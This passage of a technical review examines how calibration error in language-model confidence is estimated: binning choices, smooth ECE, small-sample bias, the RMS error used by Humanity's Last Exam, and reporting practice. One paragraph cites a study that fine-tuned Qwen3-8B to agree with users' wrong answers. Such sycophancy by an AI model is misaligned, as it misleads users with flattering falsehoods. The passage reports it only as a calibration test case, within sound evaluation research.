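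Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues proposed ECE-sweep in 2022 to choose the number of bins from the data. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as raising the number of bins for as long as accuracy keeps rising from each bin to the next. It stops there because a drop in accuracy at higher confidence is probably noise from bins that are too small. In the example, the drop is real, since accuracy falls from 100% to 80% as soon as the bins separate the two groups. The sweep therefore goes back to the previous number of bins and reports 0.035.

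Smooth ECE, introduced by Jarosław Błasiok and Preetum Nakkiran, replaces bins with a weighted average. At each point $t$ on the confidence scale, it averages the signed errors of all answers, giving more weight to those with a confidence near $t$. It then adds up the absolute values over the scale:

$$\text{smECE}_\sigma=\int_0^1\Big|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}K_\sigma(t,p_i)\,(c_i-p_i)\Big|\,dt$$

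Here $K_\sigma$ is a bell-shaped weight of width $\sigma$. There are no bin edges for an answer to cross, so a tiny change in confidence has only a tiny effect. But we still have to choose the width, and the result depends on it. In the example, the error is 0.044 at a width of 0.04, nearly 0.115 at a much smaller width, and nearly 0.035 at a much larger one. Błasiok and Nakkiran's automatic version uses the width at which the error equals the width, which is about 0.04 here.

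Each method sets how far apart two confidence values can be before their errors stop cancelling. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, summarize two 2019 papers showing that this can matter for real comparisons. Jeremy Nixon and colleagues found that the binning rule can change which recalibration method looks best. Ananya Kumar, Percy Liang and Tengyu Ma found that temperature scaling and a similar method were less well calibrated than reported. Both methods output a continuous range of values, so errors can cancel within a bin.

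### Small samples raise the ECE

Cancellation makes the ECE too low, but random variation makes it too high. Even a perfectly calibrated model won't be right on exactly 80% of the answers in its 80% bin, and ECE counts every deviation as an error, whichever direction it goes. For $n$ answers with a true chance $p$ of being right, the expected gap is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\,|\text{acc}-p|\approx\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{\pi n}}$$

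One year's AIME exam has 15 problems, and researchers often combine the two versions into a set of 30. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers all 30, with six answers at each of five confidence values. The exact expected gaps are:

| Confidence | Answers | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 6 | 0.167 |
| 0.65 | 6 | 0.153 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 0.148 |
| 0.85 | 6 | 0.113 |
| 0.95 | 6 | 0.074 |

This model's expected ECE is 0.131, even though it is perfectly calibrated. With 1,000 answers spread over the same five values, it would be 0.022.

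A calibrated model that states 0.95 for all 30 answers has an expected ECE of only 0.033, because all its answers fall in one bin. Another calibrated model could have an expected ECE of 0.131 just because it spreads its confidence over more bins, so a small test puts models with varied confidence at a disadvantage. Sampling each problem several times reduces some of this noise, but it doesn't increase the number of distinct problems.

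Khan and Misri show how to estimate how large an ECE chance alone can produce for any set of answers. They keep the model's confidence values, randomly mark each answer correct with probability equal to its confidence, and compute the ECE. They repeat this 300 times and take the 95th percentile of the simulated ECEs as the chance limit. In one group of 25 answers, the measured ECE was 0.154 and the limit was 0.195, so the ECE gave no evidence of miscalibration. In a group of 270, the measured ECE was 0.225, well above the limit of 0.036.

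The bootstrap, the usual method for computing error margins, has the same bias because it draws new samples from the measured answers, which adds a second round of random variation to the first. In an extreme example, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration without Ground Truth*, report a smooth ECE of 0.0116 for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on 14,038 MMLU answers, with a 95% bootstrap interval from 0.0119 to 0.0179, which lies entirely above the estimate.

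### The calibration error of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) publishes a calibration error for each model alongside its accuracy, but this isn't the ECE. It is a root-mean-square error, which squares the gap in each bin before averaging:

$$\text{RMS}=\sqrt{\sum_m w_m(a_m-p_m)^2}$$

The expression under the square root is the miscalibration penalty in the Brier score. For the ten invented answers used to introduce the metrics, that penalty is 0.1025, so the RMS error is 0.32, compared with an ECE of 0.28.

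With the same bins, the RMS error is never smaller than the ECE, and it gives more weight to large gaps. Suppose 90% of a model's answers are perfectly calibrated and the other 10% are overconfident by 50 points. The ECE is 0.05 and the RMS error is 0.16. Comparing one model's RMS error with another model's ECE could easily lead to the wrong conclusion.

The benchmark's scoring code sorts the answers by stated confidence and puts about 100 in each bin. In a bin with accuracy $a_m$ and $n_m$ answers, random variation adds $a_m(1-a_m)/n_m$ to the expected squared gap between confidence and accuracy. With 100 answers per bin, a perfectly calibrated model would still have an RMS error of about 0.03 if its accuracy were 10% in every bin and 0.05 if it were 50%. An error of that size is negligible for a model with a measured error of 0.8, but not for one with a measured error of 0.07.

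Kumar, Liang and Ma proposed subtracting an estimate of this noise, $\hat{a}_m(1-\hat{a}_m)/(n_m-1)$, from each squared gap, where $\hat{a}_m$ is the measured accuracy. The noise is easier to remove from a squared gap than from an ECE because it has a simple formula there. In the 30-problem AIME example, uncorrected noise would give the perfectly calibrated model an RMS error of about 0.17.

Like the ECE, HLE's calibration error changes with accuracy. If a model's stated confidence were 90% on every question, the error would fall from 0.81 to 0.40 if accuracy rose from 9% to 50%.

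### How often the conclusion changes

The size of an ECE often depends on the estimator, but the order of the models or methods changes less often. Khan and Misri studied Laya, a small model that assigns a probability to each of several listed options and writes no trace. They divided 1,065 synthetic questions into four groups by type and number of options, then averaged the groups' ECEs. They compared the original probabilities with two recalibration methods, both fitted separately for each group:

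| Probabilities | 5 equal-width | 10 equal-width | 15 equal-width | 20 equal-width | 10 equal-mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.133 | 0.143 | 0.149 | 0.156 | 0.141 |
| After temperature scaling | 0.065 | 0.073 | 0.085 | 0.090 | 0.091 |
| After isotonic regression | 0.096 | 0.108 | 0.111 | 0.116 | 0.105 |

The order is the same in all five columns, with temperature scaling ahead under every binning rule. But all five columns use the same random split of the questions into fitting and test sets. When Khan and Misri averaged over ten such splits, isotonic regression did slightly better than temperature scaling (0.074 against 0.078), so temperature scaling's apparent lead depended on the split.

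Pooling the questions mattered more than either choice. The original probabilities had an ECE of 0.073 over all questions, about half the average for the four groups. One group was overconfident by 22 points and the largest was underconfident by 5, so their errors partly cancelled, as they do within a bin. The same can happen when a study pools several benchmarks before computing one ECE.

Kong and colleagues tested six binning rules on three models with about 8 billion parameters, using answer-token probabilities on three multiple-choice benchmarks. For Qwen3-8B on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of part of MMLU, the ECE before recalibration was 0.1269 under all six rules. The model was presumably overconfident in every bin, so there was no underconfidence to offset the overconfidence. After recalibration with their method, the ECE ranged from 0.035 to 0.071 depending on the rule. The choice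 of binning rule therefore matters most for well-calibrated models, where researchers are also most likely to compare small differences.

They compared their method with DACA, which fits a temperature on questions where a model and its base version give the same answer. The better method changed with the binning rule in two of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. One was nearly a tie, and the other was Ministral-3-8B on MMLU, where DACA had the lower error with ten equal-width bins (0.054 against 0.063) but the higher error with fifteen equal-mass bins (0.086 against 0.068). DACA also had the lower smooth ECE there (0.051 against 0.063).

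Smooth and binned ECE values aren't interchangeable either. Before recalibration, Qwen3-8B's smooth ECE on MMLU-Redux was 0.151, compared with 0.127 for the binned versions. Smoothing shouldn't increase the error if every bin is overconfident, so the difference may come from how the software handles confidence values close to 1.

One model can have a higher ECE than another under every binning rule just by chance, because the rules reuse the same answers and so mostly share the same sampling error. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, trained Qwen3-8B to agree with users' wrong answers and tested it on 1,000 MMLU questions. Its ECE was 0.097 before the training and 0.103 after. ECE was higher after the training with 11, 15 or 32 bins, but each 95% interval was about 0.05 wide, and a difference this large would arise by chance 38% of the time.

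Kong and colleagues estimated how many graded answers it takes to tell which of two models has the lower ECE. They drew random subsets of different sizes and found the smallest size at which the subsets identified the right model at least 97.5% of the time. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Redux, where the two ECEs differed by 0.23, about 50 answers were enough. For Ministral-3-8B on CommonsenseQA, where they differed by 0.034, it took 750. The 750 figure is probably too low for new questions, because the benchmark has only about 1,220 questions and any two subsets of 750 share many of them.

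Most of these results come from models that answered without a long trace, but the arithmetic is the same for reasoning models. The estimator also matters less than some other choices. In Kim and Kang's comparison of stated and token confidence, changing the text before the answer had at least ten times the effect of changing the estimator.

### Whether the best ECE means the best AUROC

ECE and AUROC measure different things, so they could favour different readouts. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, tested this on 347,496 traces from six open-weight reasoning models, including Qwen3-14B and QwQ-32B. They trained various estimators to predict from a trace whether its answer was right, using up to 10,000 questions per model. They then tested the estimators on six other datasets in maths, finance, medicine, law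 and general reasoning. These are the averages for seven of the ten methods in their main comparison:

| Method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text model that reads the trace in sections (ETTIN-HGA) | 0.148 | 0.211 | 0.670 |
| Simple graph network (GNN-SB-GCN) | 0.150 | 0.216 | 0.653 |
| Text model that reads the whole trace (ETTIN) | 0.160 | 0.217 | 0.672 |
| Complex graph network (GNN-SR-Transformer) | 0.175 | 0.208 | 0.656 |
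| Token-probability statistics (TLCC-CONV) | 0.178 | 0.222 | 0.639 |
| Probe on each section (PHSV) | 0.197 | 0.251 | 0.598 |
| Stated confidence (YVCE) | 0.279 | 0.307 | 0.603 |

A different method scores best on each metric. Still, the results in Khanmohammadi and colleagues give little support for their conclusion that there is a persistent trade-off between discrimination and calibration. The method with the best ECE has an AUROC only 0.002 below the best, which is much smaller than the standard deviations of the two methods' AUROCs across the reasoning models (0.03 and 0.04). Across all ten methods, those with a better ECE also tended to have a better AUROC (rank correlation of about 0.8).

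A real trade-off between AUROC and ECE would also be surprising, because recalibrating with a strictly increasing map can improve ECE without changing AUROC. The researchers found that versions of an estimator selected by AUROC alone were often poorly calibrated, so they selected on a weighted sum of the two metrics instead. They could also have selected by AUROC and recalibrated afterwards.

Stated confidence has by far the worst ECE in the table, but the comparison is unfair because the other methods were trained on graded answers and stated confidence was not. Fitting a recalibration map on the same answers might close much of the gap. The AUROC of stated confidence, 0.603, is a better guide to how much information it contains.

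The traces may also be unusual because the researchers limited each response to 4,096 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model. The 24-billion-parameter Magistral Small was marked right on only 14% of the GSM8K training questions, far below what a model of its size should manage. Many of its responses may have reached the limit before giving an answer, in which case an estimator could score well partly by recognizing unfinished traces.

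### What to report

For stated confidence, the most useful result to publish is a table of every value the model used, how many answers received it, and how many of those were right. For GPT-5.2 in Dai and Wang's study, this table would have 21 rows. Readers could use it to calculate the ECE with any bins, as well as the RMS error, Brier score and AUROC. They could also see at once whether most answers had the same confidence.

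When confidence takes only a few distinct values, each value can be its own bin. This avoids having to choose bin edges and prevents overconfidence at one value from cancelling underconfidence at another. Rare values need care, because a bin with three answers adds mostly noise. Token probabilities and other continuous scores need a histogram instead, preferably with narrower bins near 1, where most of the answers are.

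A paper that relies on ECE should give at least two estimates that group answers differently, such as equal-width and equal-mass bins, and state which edge each bin includes. If the methods rank differently across these estimates, the ECE doesn't show which is better calibrated. The paper should also report the chance level from Khan and Misri's simulation next to any ECE from a small test.

To compare two models, researchers should resample the questions and recompute the difference between the models each time. Separate intervals for each model are less informative because many of the same questions are hard for both models.

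The ECE is best reported with the Brier score, AUROC and accuracy. It also helps to report how many answers had no usable confidence. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, for example, computes accuracy over all responses but calibration only over those with a valid confidence, so the two figures can describe different sets of answers.
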